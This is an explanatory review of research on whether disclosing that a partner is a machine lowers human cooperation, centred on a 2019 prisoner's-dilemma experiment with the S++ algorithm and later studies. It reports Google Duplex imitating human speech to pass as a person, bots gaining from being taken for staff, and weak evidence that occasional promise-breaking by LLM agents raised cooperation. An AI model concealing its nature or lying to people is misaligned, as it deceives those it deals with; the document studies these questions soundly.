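# The transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation: the 2019 experiment and its bearing on disclosure

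## Background: the question, the game and the algorithm

The transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation is the possibility that a machine works less well once people know it is a machine. Many automated systems can do their job only if the people they deal with cooperate. Disclosure means telling a person, before or during an interaction, that their partner is a machine. If people treat machines worse than they treat one another, disclosure could make the machine less useful, even to the person who is told. The phrase comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), which found that people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but only when they believed the bots were human.

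The study had six authors. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and Zakariyah Soroye were computer scientists at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, and Talal Rahwan worked at New York University Abu Dhabi. Jacob Crandall, who designed the algorithm behind the bots, was at Brigham Young University in Utah, and Jean-François Bonnefon was at the Toulouse School of Economics. Iyad Rahwan led a group at the MIT Media Lab. He and Bonnefon also belonged to a Berlin research institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where they worked in its Center for Humans and Machines. The institute's press release on the study, *Human-Machine Interactions*, gave the everyday example of a help desk, where a bot might solve a caller's problem faster if the caller believed it was a member of staff.

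### Google Duplex

The 2019 paper framed its question around Google Duplex, a voice assistant that phones businesses on its user's behalf. Google presented it at a developer conference on 8 May 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018). Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine, and Fortune (2018) summed up the reaction as "good tech; bad ethics".

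Critics accused Duplex of deceit, not just of failing to say it was a machine, because its speech included "ums" and "ahs". Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine would ordinarily have no use for such hesitations except to make listeners believe they were talking to a person. Some critics wanted machines to identify themselves at the start of every conversation. Google soon promised that Duplex would do so (9to5Google, *Google Duplex will identify itself when Assistant places phone calls for you*), and it did in later demonstrations for journalists (Silicon UK, *Google's Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot*, 2018).

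Critics had suggested giving Duplex an obviously robotic voice, but Scott Huffman, a Google executive on the Assistant team, told reporters that "people will probably hang up". BNN Bloomberg (2018) published the remark two days after the demonstration. Huffman was guessing, but the 2019 study supplied data on a related question. Duplex cannot have inspired the experiment, because the participants played between December 2017 and January 2018, months before the public had heard of it.

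Earlier evidence suggested that people treat machines worse than they treat humans. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and colleagues in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a human. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites other work in which people lied and cheated more when they believed the other party was a machine. This pattern is now called the machine penalty, the amount by which people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a recent paper on large language models (AI systems that learn from text and can converse in ordinary language), uses the term.

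### The prisoner's dilemma

The 2019 study measured cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player earns. The same pair plays many rounds. The payoffs below are illustrative and come from a standard version of the game in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). Mutual cooperation was also worth 3 in the 2019 experiment. Each cell gives the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

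| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, the player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who cares only about the payoff doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

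If the same two people play ten rounds, they earn 30 each by always cooperating and 10 each by always defecting. If one of them plays tit-for-tat, that player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Against this partner, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns 25, and always cooperating earns 30. The most a player can earn against this partner is 32, by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the partner can no longer respond.

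Last-round defection creates a problem for experimenters. If both players know that round ten is the last, both expect defection there, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters usually avoid this by hiding the length of the game. Suppose that another round follows with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is then worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting from the start is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more.

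All of this assumes that the partner responds to what the player does. Against someone who always defects, a player earns nothing by cooperating for ten rounds and 10 by defecting in all of them. A player's beliefs about the partner therefore matter a great deal, and the word "bot" could change behaviour just by changing those beliefs. Someone who expects a program to play selfishly, or to ignore what its partner does, has a sound reason to defect even if they have no ill will towards machines.

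The 2019 study measured efficiency as the human players' cooperation rate, the share of their decisions in which they chose to cooperate.

### How S++ chooses its moves

The bots in the experiment had about fifty rounds to learn how to play with a stranger. Most learning algorithms need far longer. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, had eight of them play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Only one, S++, reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two others had settled into mutual defection by then, and the rest were still playing almost at random.

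S++ is quick because it only has to learn which of a short list of complete strategies to follow, rather than build up its behaviour move by move. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) gave it twelve strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, four "leaders" and eight "followers".

A leader strategy aims at a particular outcome, such as mutual cooperation, and punishes a partner who profits by departing from it. Suppose the partner defects once and collects 5 points. S++ then defects until the gain is gone. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 points from two rounds, the same as cooperation would have earned. The rule adds a small margin, so the punishment lasts a second round. The partner ends up with 7 points from three rounds instead of 9, and S++ goes back to cooperating.

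Most of the followers play their side of a particular outcome without punishing the partner; one of them always cooperates. The list also has a cautious strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff (in this game, by always defecting) and one that records how the partner usually moves after each outcome and calculates the best reply. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) added a "preventative" strategy, which is meant to keep the two players' payoffs equal so that the partner gains nothing by deviating. The version in *Cooperating with machines* had thirteen strategies: five leaders, five matching followers and three others.

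S++ chooses among them using its aspiration level, α, which is its current estimate of its average payoff per round. In the 2019 experiment, α started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. S++ then repeats the following cycle.

1. It works out the potential of each strategy, roughly the best average payoff the strategy could earn against a partner who responds sensibly.
2. It sets aside every strategy whose potential is below α.
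3. It follows one of the remaining strategies for an episode of m rounds. In the 2014 version an episode ends when one of the game's four possible outcomes comes up for a second time, so it lasts only a few rounds.
4. It moves α towards R, the average payoff it earned in the episode: new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R. Crandall set λ, the learning rate, at 0.99, which makes α change slowly.
5. If R is at least as high as the new α, it keeps its strategy. Otherwise it keeps the strategy with probability (R/α)ᵐ, and failing that draws one at random from those that still qualify.

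Suppose a bot and a person have been cooperating, the bot's aspiration level α is 3, and the bot is following the leader strategy that aims at mutual cooperation. The person then starts defecting in every round. The bot earns 0 in the first of these rounds, then punishes the person and earns 1 in each of the next two. Mutual defection has now occurred twice, so the episode ends after m = 3 rounds with an average payoff of R = 0.67. The new aspiration level is 0.99³ × 3 + (1 − 0.99³) × 0.67, or about 2.93, and the chance of keeping the strategy is (0.67/2.93)³, a little over 1 per cent.

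A new draw is therefore nearly certain, but it may not change much. The four leader strategies on the 2014 list have potentials of 3 (mutual cooperation), 2.5 (taking turns to exploit each other), 2 (alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection) and 1 (mutual defection). Only the first exceeds 2.93. If the bot kept earning two-thirds of a point per round, α would take 24 rounds to fall to 2.5, where the second strategy would qualify. After fifty rounds α would be about 2.1, still too high for the other two. If the person had gone back to cooperating after the first episode, the bot would have earned 3 per round, more than α, and would certainly have kept its strategy.

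What the partner knows or thinks about bots can affect S++ only through the partner's moves. If the partner defects often, α falls, and S++ can then choose strategies that yield less than mutual cooperation. So if cooperation falls after disclosure, part of the fall may come from the person's reluctance and part from the bot's adjustment to it.

### S++ with human partners

S++ had an excellent record against other programs. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms on six measures of performance, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and S++ never ranked below second. People were harder. When the researchers paired S++ with human participants in four different games, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of humans also failed to cooperate consistently, so the fault did not lie with the algorithm alone. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in their 2014 study of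 58 people, almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, had likewise found that S++ earned about as much from human partners as humans did. (These percentages are not comparable with the cooperation rate in the 2019 study. Two players who each cooperate half the time, independently of one another, will both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds.)

To address this, Crandall and colleagues built a version of S++ called S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which can send messages from a fixed set before each round. The messages reflect the strategy it is using. S# proposes a plan, threatens punishment, complains when the partner deviates and announces forgiveness once the punishment is over. It also favours strategies that fit the partner's proposals, though it pays less attention to a partner who keeps breaking their word. Without messages, S# is identical to S++.

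Three studies of S# involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, both in pairs of humans and in pairs of a human and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either kind of pair. The researchers traced the difference to two human habits that S# rarely showed. Many participants defected after cooperation was already under way, which almost always left them worse off, and many did not do what they had said they would.

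Participants judged S# to be human about as often as they judged real people to be human. The computer interface hid the partner's identity, and the 2014 study had hidden it too, so participants in both studies did not know whether they were playing with a person or a bot. The 2019 experiment returned to S++, which sends no messages, and varied what the experimenters told participants about their partner.

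## The 2019 experiment: design, results and limits

### Separating the label from the play

People may cooperate differently with a bot than with a human because the bot behaves differently or because they know it is a bot. To separate these effects, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues misinformed about half of their participants. They told some people who played with a bot that their partner was human, and some who played with a human that their partner was a bot. The 698 participants fell into four groups, and each person played at least 50 rounds.

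| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 people (opaque bot) | 188 people (transparent bot) |

Within a row, only the label changes and the kind of partner is the same, so a difference in cooperation is an effect of the label. Differences within a column, where the label is the same, come from how the partner plays. The paper uses "purported bot" and "purported human" for the partner participants believed they had, whether or not they were right. In all, 368 people faced a purported bot and 330 a purported human.

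In one condition, 180 people played with a human labelled "bot". This condition tests whether the label lowers cooperation even when no bot is present. Without it, a gap in cooperation between opaque and transparent bots might come from some peculiarity in how S++ treats wary partners.

The researchers recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran five sessions between 2 December 2017 and 13 January 2018. After the game, participants had to recall what the researchers had told them about their partner. Ten answered incorrectly, so the researchers discarded their data and their partners' data, a total of 20 data points. Another 56 people dropped out or declined to take part, without giving reasons. The paper's reporting summary does not break down these 56 by group, which is a limitation because people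 who learned that they faced a bot may have been more likely to quit.

The recall question tested memory, and participants could remember the label without believing it. Doubts about the label would make the groups behave more alike, so the experiment may understate the effect of firmly believing it.

The paper's main text describes random assignment to groups, but its reporting summary describes a repeating order in which the first two people to sign up played each other and the third played a bot. Sign-up order is probably close enough to random. But this pattern would put twice as many people in human pairs as with bots, and the totals are nearly equal, at 350 and 348. The totals would fit if the researchers had counted only one member of each human pair, though nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

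The main text also does not specify whether both members of a human pair were told the same thing about their partner. The researchers cannot have told the two members different things in every pair, because the two groups would then have been equal in size, and they were not. If both members of a pair believed they were playing a bot, each faced a partner who was also reluctant to cooperate, and the gap between the two human groups reflects the reluctance of both players.

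### The label's effect, from the first round to the fiftieth

People who played with bots cooperated in 46 per cent of their decisions, compared with 41 per cent for people who played with humans. These figures include both truthfully and falsely labelled partners. The gap grew during the game because cooperation with human partners declined from round to round, while cooperation with bots held steady.

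Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured the label's early effect with a separate regression for each of the first three rounds. In rounds 2 and 3 they also accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. If these binomial regressions were logistic, as is usual, each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting). The standard error of 0.15 in round 1 supports this reading, since a logistic model would give about that value for groups of 330 and 368 people who cooperate roughly half the time. The last column below shows what each coefficient would mean for someone who would cooperate with a purported bot half the time.

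| Round | Effect of the label "human" (standard error) | 95% interval | Chance of cooperating rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 (0.15) | −0.16 to 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.47 (0.16) | 0.16 to 0.78 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.09 to 0.71 | 60% |

The label's effect is statistically significant only in rounds 2 and 3. For comparison, a partner's cooperation in round 1 had a coefficient of 0.98 in round 2, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of cooperating to 73 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the label mattered about half as much as the partner's previous move.

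A further regression covered all 50 rounds and accounted for similarities among choices by the same person or within the same game. The label "bot" lowered cooperation (z = −3.5, where values beyond about ±2 count as significant). Cooperation also fell over time (z = −8.2), but the trend differed sharply between human and bot partners (z = 8.3). The label's effect did not change significantly during the game. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated that disclosure lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

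The most important comparison for disclosure is between a transparent bot and a human whom the participant knows to be human. Early in the game, participants cooperated less with the transparent bot. By the end the two were level, because cooperation between humans had declined while cooperation with the bot had stayed at the same mediocre rate throughout. An opaque bot did better than a human partner over the whole game.

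The paper plots these four groups as curves without giving their averages, but they can be roughly estimated. If the label changed cooperation by ten points with both kinds of partner, the overall rates of 46 and 41 per cent imply about 51 per cent cooperation with opaque bots, 46 with known humans, 41 with transparent bots and 36 with humans whom participants took for bots. On these estimates, cooperation was five points higher with opaque bots than with known humans, and five points lower with transparent bots.

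The finding that the label reduces cooperation is well supported. The evidence that a transparent bot does worse than a human is weaker, because it rests on comparing fitted curves that had met by round 50. Over a longer game, the transparent bot might have pulled ahead. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues do not report a direct test of transparent bots against known humans. Their 50-round regression also cannot show whether the label hurts bots more than it hurts humans, because it tests the label and the true partner separately, with no interaction term.

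### Was it a prior bias?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people did not recover from their "prior bias against bots", even after seeing the bots cooperate. In a commentary in the same journal, *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, Rovatsos (2019) also took the result as evidence that humans are biased against AI systems even when the systems behave better than people. Talal Rahwan told Scientific American (*People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*) that the team had hoped participants would learn to trust the bot, but "people just stuck to their prejudice" whatever the algorithm did.

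If people bring a bias to the game, it should show in round 1, when they know nothing about the partner except the label. The gap in that round was small and not significant. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating with a purported bot, the 95 per cent interval runs from 4 percentage points less cooperation with a purported human to 10 points more. That range is compatible with no initial bias, but also with one as large as the penalty over the whole game. The intervals for rounds 1 and 2 also overlap, so it is not clear that the gap opened only in round 2.

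Round 2 offers better evidence that people judged the two kinds of partner differently. Both players choose at the same time, so the partner's first move could not have been a reaction to the participant's. After the same first move, whether cooperation or defection, participants who thought their partner was a bot were less likely to cooperate in round 2 than those who thought it was human.

Participants may have cooperated less when told their partner was a bot because they disliked machines, because they believed programs ignore what their partners do, or because they were curious and defected once or twice to see how the program would respond. The paper's analysis does not include what participants expected of their partners, so it cannot distinguish prejudice from a guess about how bots play.

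Later rounds are harder to interpret because S++ reacts. If someone defects because of the label, the bot may punish them, and they may answer the punishment with more defection. The bot's aspiration level, the payoff it currently expects, shows that something of this kind happened. It fell during games with people, further for transparent bots than for opaque ones (t = −14.9). When the researchers simulated 50 games between copies of S++, the level stayed much higher. (The t value probably exaggerates the precision of the estimate, since a bot's aspiration level changes slowly and successive readings are far from independent.)

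S++ settles for less cooperation when it expects less, so people who knew they were playing a bot probably met a less cooperative one, on average, than people who thought they were playing a human. This weakens the claim that participants kept their bias despite the bot's friendly behaviour, because some of them had caused the bot to behave worse, and its later behaviour gave them less reason to trust it.

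An experimenter can reduce this problem by fixing the partner's strategy in advance. A later study, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used partners that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat, and separately varied whether participants thought the partner was a bot or a human. With the label held constant, the odds that participants cooperated were about 2.5 times as high against tit-for-tat as against random play. People respond strongly to how a partner plays, so if S++ played differently with people who knew it was a bot, that could account for much of the ten points.

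The ten-point penalty is still real. The label set off the whole sequence, including the bot's reactions, and a company deciding whether its S++ bot should identify itself would want to know the total effect. But the size of the penalty depends on the algorithm as well as the participants. A more forgiving bot might have lost less cooperation through disclosure, or participants might have exploited it more.

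### An attempted remedy

If people cooperate less with bots because they misjudge them, accurate advice might help. To test this, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told a further 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better when they treated the bot as if it were human. The advice had essentially no effect on how these participants behaved.

The researchers concluded that simple debiasing cannot solve the tradeoff. That seems fair for this one sentence of advice, which was rather vague. It did not mention that the bot would reward cooperation, punish defection and forgive lapses, so a participant who believed the advice might still not have known what to do. Treating a partner "as a human" does not reliably lead to cooperation either, since people who played with humans defected more often than they cooperated.

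The comparison could also have missed a modest improvement. The paper presents it as a curve on a graph, without a separate statistical test. If participants' individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, comparing two groups of about 190 would give a margin of error of roughly six points either way. An effect would probably have been visible if the remedy recovered the whole ten-point penalty, but might not have been if it recovered only a third.

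### Cooperation as a measure of efficiency

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured efficiency by how often the human player cooperated. They acknowledge that cooperating is not always the best choice, since a partner could exploit it. They defend the measure by reporting that participants who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.52 in games with humans and 0.58 in games with bots.

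A correlation like this can arise even when every act of cooperation lowers the player's own earnings. Under the standard payoffs, players earn 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection; when only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose one participant cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds with a partner who always cooperates, and so earns 3.4 points per round. A second participant cooperates in 20 per cent of rounds with a partner who always defects, and earns 0.8. The first participant earns more because their partner cooperates, and both participants would have earned more by defecting every time.

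Real partners do respond, and a person who cooperates with S++ can expect to gain from it over many rounds, but the correlation cannot show how much. Profits follow *mutual* cooperation far more closely. In the last of the three studies of S# by Crandall and colleagues, the correlation between a player's payoff and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated was 0.91. A measure based on both players' choices, or on their combined earnings, would have been closer to what most people mean by efficiency.

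The paper's main results show that people who knew they were playing a bot cooperated less. They do not include average earnings for the four groups, so they do not establish how much money, if any, participants lost by knowing, although Scientific American described the bot's strategy as "clearly more beneficial to both players". In a prisoner's dilemma, some of any loss from reduced cooperation would fall on the bot, and therefore on its owner.

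### From the laboratory to the help desk

The opaque bots never spoke or wrote to participants, who took them for human because the researchers said they were. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people treat a partner they believe is human, but little about whether a machine could sustain that belief in conversation. If people began to suspect halfway through a call that a voice assistant was a machine, it might do worse than one that had identified itself at the start.

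The design also lacks a group that received no information about their partner. In ordinary life, the alternative to disclosure is usually silence, and people who are told nothing might assume the partner is human, assume it is a bot, or not think about it. The experiment instead compared people who were told "bot" with people who were told "human". If people who are told nothing are unsure what they are dealing with, the gap between disclosure and silence would probably be smaller than the one measured.

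Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe their setup as far from capturing the psychological subtleties of dealing with a system like Google Duplex. They limit their finding to one kind of transparency (disclosing that the partner is not human) and one kind of efficiency (cooperation in a social dilemma). They suggest testing other kinds of disclosure, such as describing the bot's ability to learn and its tendency to cooperate, and other measures of success, such as speed or customer satisfaction.

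The help-desk example in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release comes from the paper, which suggests that callers who distrust a bot might wait for a staff member even though the bot could solve their problem sooner. The experiment measured neither the speed nor the quality of help, and a caller with a broken router has much less to gain by cheating the help desk than a player has by defecting.

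Virginia Dignum, who led a research group on social and ethical AI at Umeå University in Sweden and had no part in the study, told Scientific American that she would like to see the tradeoff tested beyond this setup. Rahwan similarly told el-Showk (2019), in *Human bias burdens bots*, that researchers still don't know which applications involve a tradeoff. Disclosure might even help in some applications. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of negative feedback about a product or someone's performance, which people may find easier to give to a bot because they needn't worry about embarrassing it.

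## Later experiments: when the machine penalty persists and when it disappears

### Human groups with a machine label

In the 2019 experiment, S++ reacted to reluctant partners, so part of the measured penalty may have come from the bot's reactions. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon, T. Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used no bots. The researchers put 1,988 people in the United States into groups of four. Every player was human, but in some groups they told each participant that the other three were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions".

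The groups played a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the four players. Each token contributed is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24.

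Each group played 20 rounds under one of five sets of rules. Under some of these sets, players could pay 4 tokens to give another player 12 or take 12 from them. The machine penalty in the table is the difference in average contribution between groups labelled human and groups labelled machine.

| Rules | Participants | Machine penalty, in tokens out of 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Players see only the group's total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
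| Players see each contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Players can also reward | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Players can also punish | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Players can do either | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions under both labels, so only the combination closed the gap between them. Compared with either one alone, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in groups labelled machine and lowered them by 1 token in groups labelled human, although the second change was not statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing may therefore come from people cooperating less with supposed humans. It is also uncertain whether the combination narrows the gap more than punishment alone, because a rough calculation from the intervals puts the difference between those two conditions at 2.2 tokens, with a margin of error of about 2.5.

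Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the data, and they describe it as exploratory. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards for less. People rewarded by supposed humans kept their contributions steady. The difference disappeared once punishment was also possible. Players used only 2 to 4 per cent of their opportunities to punish, so if this explanation is right, the threat of punishment was enough to stop people from cutting their contributions.

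The design still doesn't isolate one person's reaction to the label, because everyone in a machine-labelled group believed the same thing about the others, and each player's low contributions could discourage the rest. The researchers also recruited for different conditions on different days and treated this as equivalent to random assignment.

### When ChatGPT decides for a person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied a machine that acts for someone else. They recruited 3,552 people online in Britain, of whom 2,905 played five economic games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In the games, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for a participant, who still received the money. Each game consisted of a single decision, and players learned nothing about earlier results.

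In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 per cent of participants cooperated when the other person decided and 49 per cent when ChatGPT decided for that person. The same people answered for both cases, which makes the comparison precise but also encourages them to treat the cases differently. The gap might be smaller if each person faced only one case.

Other participants knew that their partner could hand the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether the partner had done so. In every game, they behaved much as people did towards a human, even though they expected partners to delegate. People in this condition in fact delegated 41 per cent of their decisions. The 2019 experiment had no such group. In this setting, at least, leaving delegation undisclosed preserved practically all the cooperation that a human partner would have received.

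In this game, mutual cooperation paid each player 5 units and mutual defection paid each 3. When only one player defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. If 56 per cent of opponents cooperate with it, the person it represents earns 3.24 units on average and the opponent 6.32. If disclosure lowers the rate to 49 per cent, the person represented earns 2.96 and the opponent 6.53. The person represented loses 0.28 and the opponent gains 0.21, so their combined earnings fall by less than 1 per cent. A fall in the cooperation rate, which was the 2019 measure of efficiency, can therefore be mostly a transfer from one person to another.

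A label can affect feelings in a similar way. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany answer a series of questions in writing and read a partner's answers. Other students or PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written those answers in advance, so the partner could not react to the participant. Among the 334 students in the label comparison, those who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on a nine-point scale, against 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI. The second group also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198.

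When answers were labeled "human" and the questions were personal, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 against 3.85). This resembles the 2019 result for opaque bots. According to the paper's full title, the AI has this advantage only under a human label, but the evidence for this is weaker because the label did not significantly change the advantage (p = 0.155). The study also did not yield a measure of cooperation. Participants played a trust game for money, but nearly half gave the maximum, so Kleinert and colleagues left the game out of their analysis.

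### Distrust or exploitation?

Someone may defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. Both motives lead to the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so researchers need to ask people what they expect, or use other games, to tell the motives apart.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that participants cooperated less with AI partners than with humans and felt less guilty about exploiting them. Distrust cannot explain this result, because participants expected the AI partners to be as cooperative as humans.

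The other games played by Dvorak and colleagues point to both motives. In their trust game, one player could send 2 units to the other, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the receiver decided how much of the 6 units to return. Receivers returned 2.55 units when a person had trusted them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made the decision for that person. Receivers had nothing to fear, because their partner had no further move, but they were less generous after ChatGPT's decision even though the money went to a person either way.

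In the coordination game, both players picked a planet from a list of five and earned more if they picked the same one. Nobody could gain by exploiting the other, but only 60 per cent made the most popular choice when ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 69 per cent when a person was. People seem to have been unsure what the machine would do. The researchers tentatively attribute their results to a general lack of trust, and participants did rate AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. This explanation fits the coordination game much better than it fits the smaller returns in the trust game.

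Broader research also suggests that people care less about machines. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People behaved less prosocially towards artificial partners, for example by sharing less money with them, a medium to large effect. Behavioural measures of trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner. The meta-analysis gives no single figure for the machine penalty, because none of the 23 types of response it analysed is cooperation itself.

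Nor did strategic economic behaviour, Zhou and colleagues' term for choices in games where each player's result depends on the other's. This counts against the view that the machine penalty is a general law. The category covers different kinds of game, so an average could hide a penalty in social dilemmas, but results did not differ significantly between the studies in it.

### Disclosed machines that match human partners

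The experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, one of three personas: a "cooperative" agent that aimed to help its human partner, a "selfish" agent that looked after its own score, or a "fair" agent that weighed both players' interests while slightly favouring its own. The 1,152 participants, mostly university students in China, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before each round, both players sent two messages. Some participants knew whether they were facing a human or an "intelligent machine", while others knew only that their partner could be either.

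People who knew whether their partner was a human or a machine cooperated about as much with fair agents as with humans, and significantly less with the other two kinds of agent. With roughly 144 people per group, a small penalty for fair agents remains possible, up to about a third of a standard deviation.

Participants' treatment of the cooperative agents is further evidence of exploitation. These agents kept every promise, and participants rated them as more trustworthy than humans, yet cooperated with them less. Some participants expected most people to exploit the agents, while others expected most people to reciprocate. Participants cooperated even less with the selfish agents, but this was because they expected those agents to defect, as they usually did.

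People still broke a larger share of the promises they made to fair agents than of those they made to one another. But the fair agents matched humans on the final cooperation rate, partly because they were better at negotiating and so reached more agreements.

Fair agents sometimes broke promises too, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Across the three personas, human cooperation was highest when agents broke promises occasionally. This is weak evidence that machines should sometimes lie, because the personas differed in many other ways and the researchers say their findings are correlations. It seems more plausible that the fair agents succeeded because they were ready to stop cooperating with people who didn't cooperate in return.

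The main results were the same for participants who did not know what kind of partner they had. This suggests that much of the shortfall for cooperative and selfish agents came from their behavior rather than from being labeled as machines.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested the effect of conversation more directly. They had 234 people at two British universities play seven prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about five rounds on average. Most participants knowingly played with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model.

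| Partner | Chat | Share of participants' decisions that were cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

One short conversation was enough to raise first-round cooperation. The rise came entirely from the human side, because GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating, with or without chat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and the human almost always defected first. Chat let people find out how the model would play, and it then largely played that way. The remedy that failed in 2019 was one vague sentence in which the researchers vouched for the bot, whereas here the model itself could propose a definite rule and answer questions about it.

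The study has no group of people who played with a human without chat, so it cannot show whether there was a machine penalty for conversation to remove. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, in which humans playing one another without chat cooperated only 26 per cent of the time. That experiment added random errors to players' moves, which makes cooperation harder, so they rightly decline to compare its cooperation level with their own, a comparison that would suggest people preferred the machine.

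When chat was available, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.051). In the last three games the difference was 3 points, which is compatible with anything from a penalty of about 7 points to an advantage of 13. The group that chatted with GPT-5.2 played at Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat played at Birmingham. A difference between the student populations could therefore explain the 8 points, though it could hardly explain a jump from 49 to 84 per cent.

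### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Partner | Messages | Country | Cooperation with supposed or actual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makovi and colleagues | Same group for 20 rounds | No | United States | Lower than with humans, unless players could both reward and punish |
| Dvorak and colleagues | One decision per game | No | Britain | Lower |
| *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* | New partner each round | Yes | China | About equal for fair agents, lower for the others |
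| Anwar and Georgalos | Same partner for about five rounds | Yes | Britain | At least equal when both kinds of partner could chat |

Conversation is the most obvious difference, and it fits the earlier finding by Crandall and colleagues that messages doubled mutual cooperation with both human and machine partners. But conversation alone is not enough, since the selfish and cooperative versions of GPT-4 wrote fluent messages and still fell short of human partners.

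The partner's strategy also matters. People have no reason except kindness to cooperate with an agent that always cooperates, and they seem to show less kindness to machines. Fair agents could withdraw their cooperation, GPT-5.2 usually answered defection with defection, and the players in the public goods game could punish. Yet S++ also punished defectors, and it still suffered a penalty in 2019. Its partners had to infer its strategy from its moves, whereas GPT-5.2 could explain itself. Perhaps a disclosed machine needs both a strategy that discourages exploitation and a way to make that strategy clear. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would vary the label, the strategy and the chance to talk separately.

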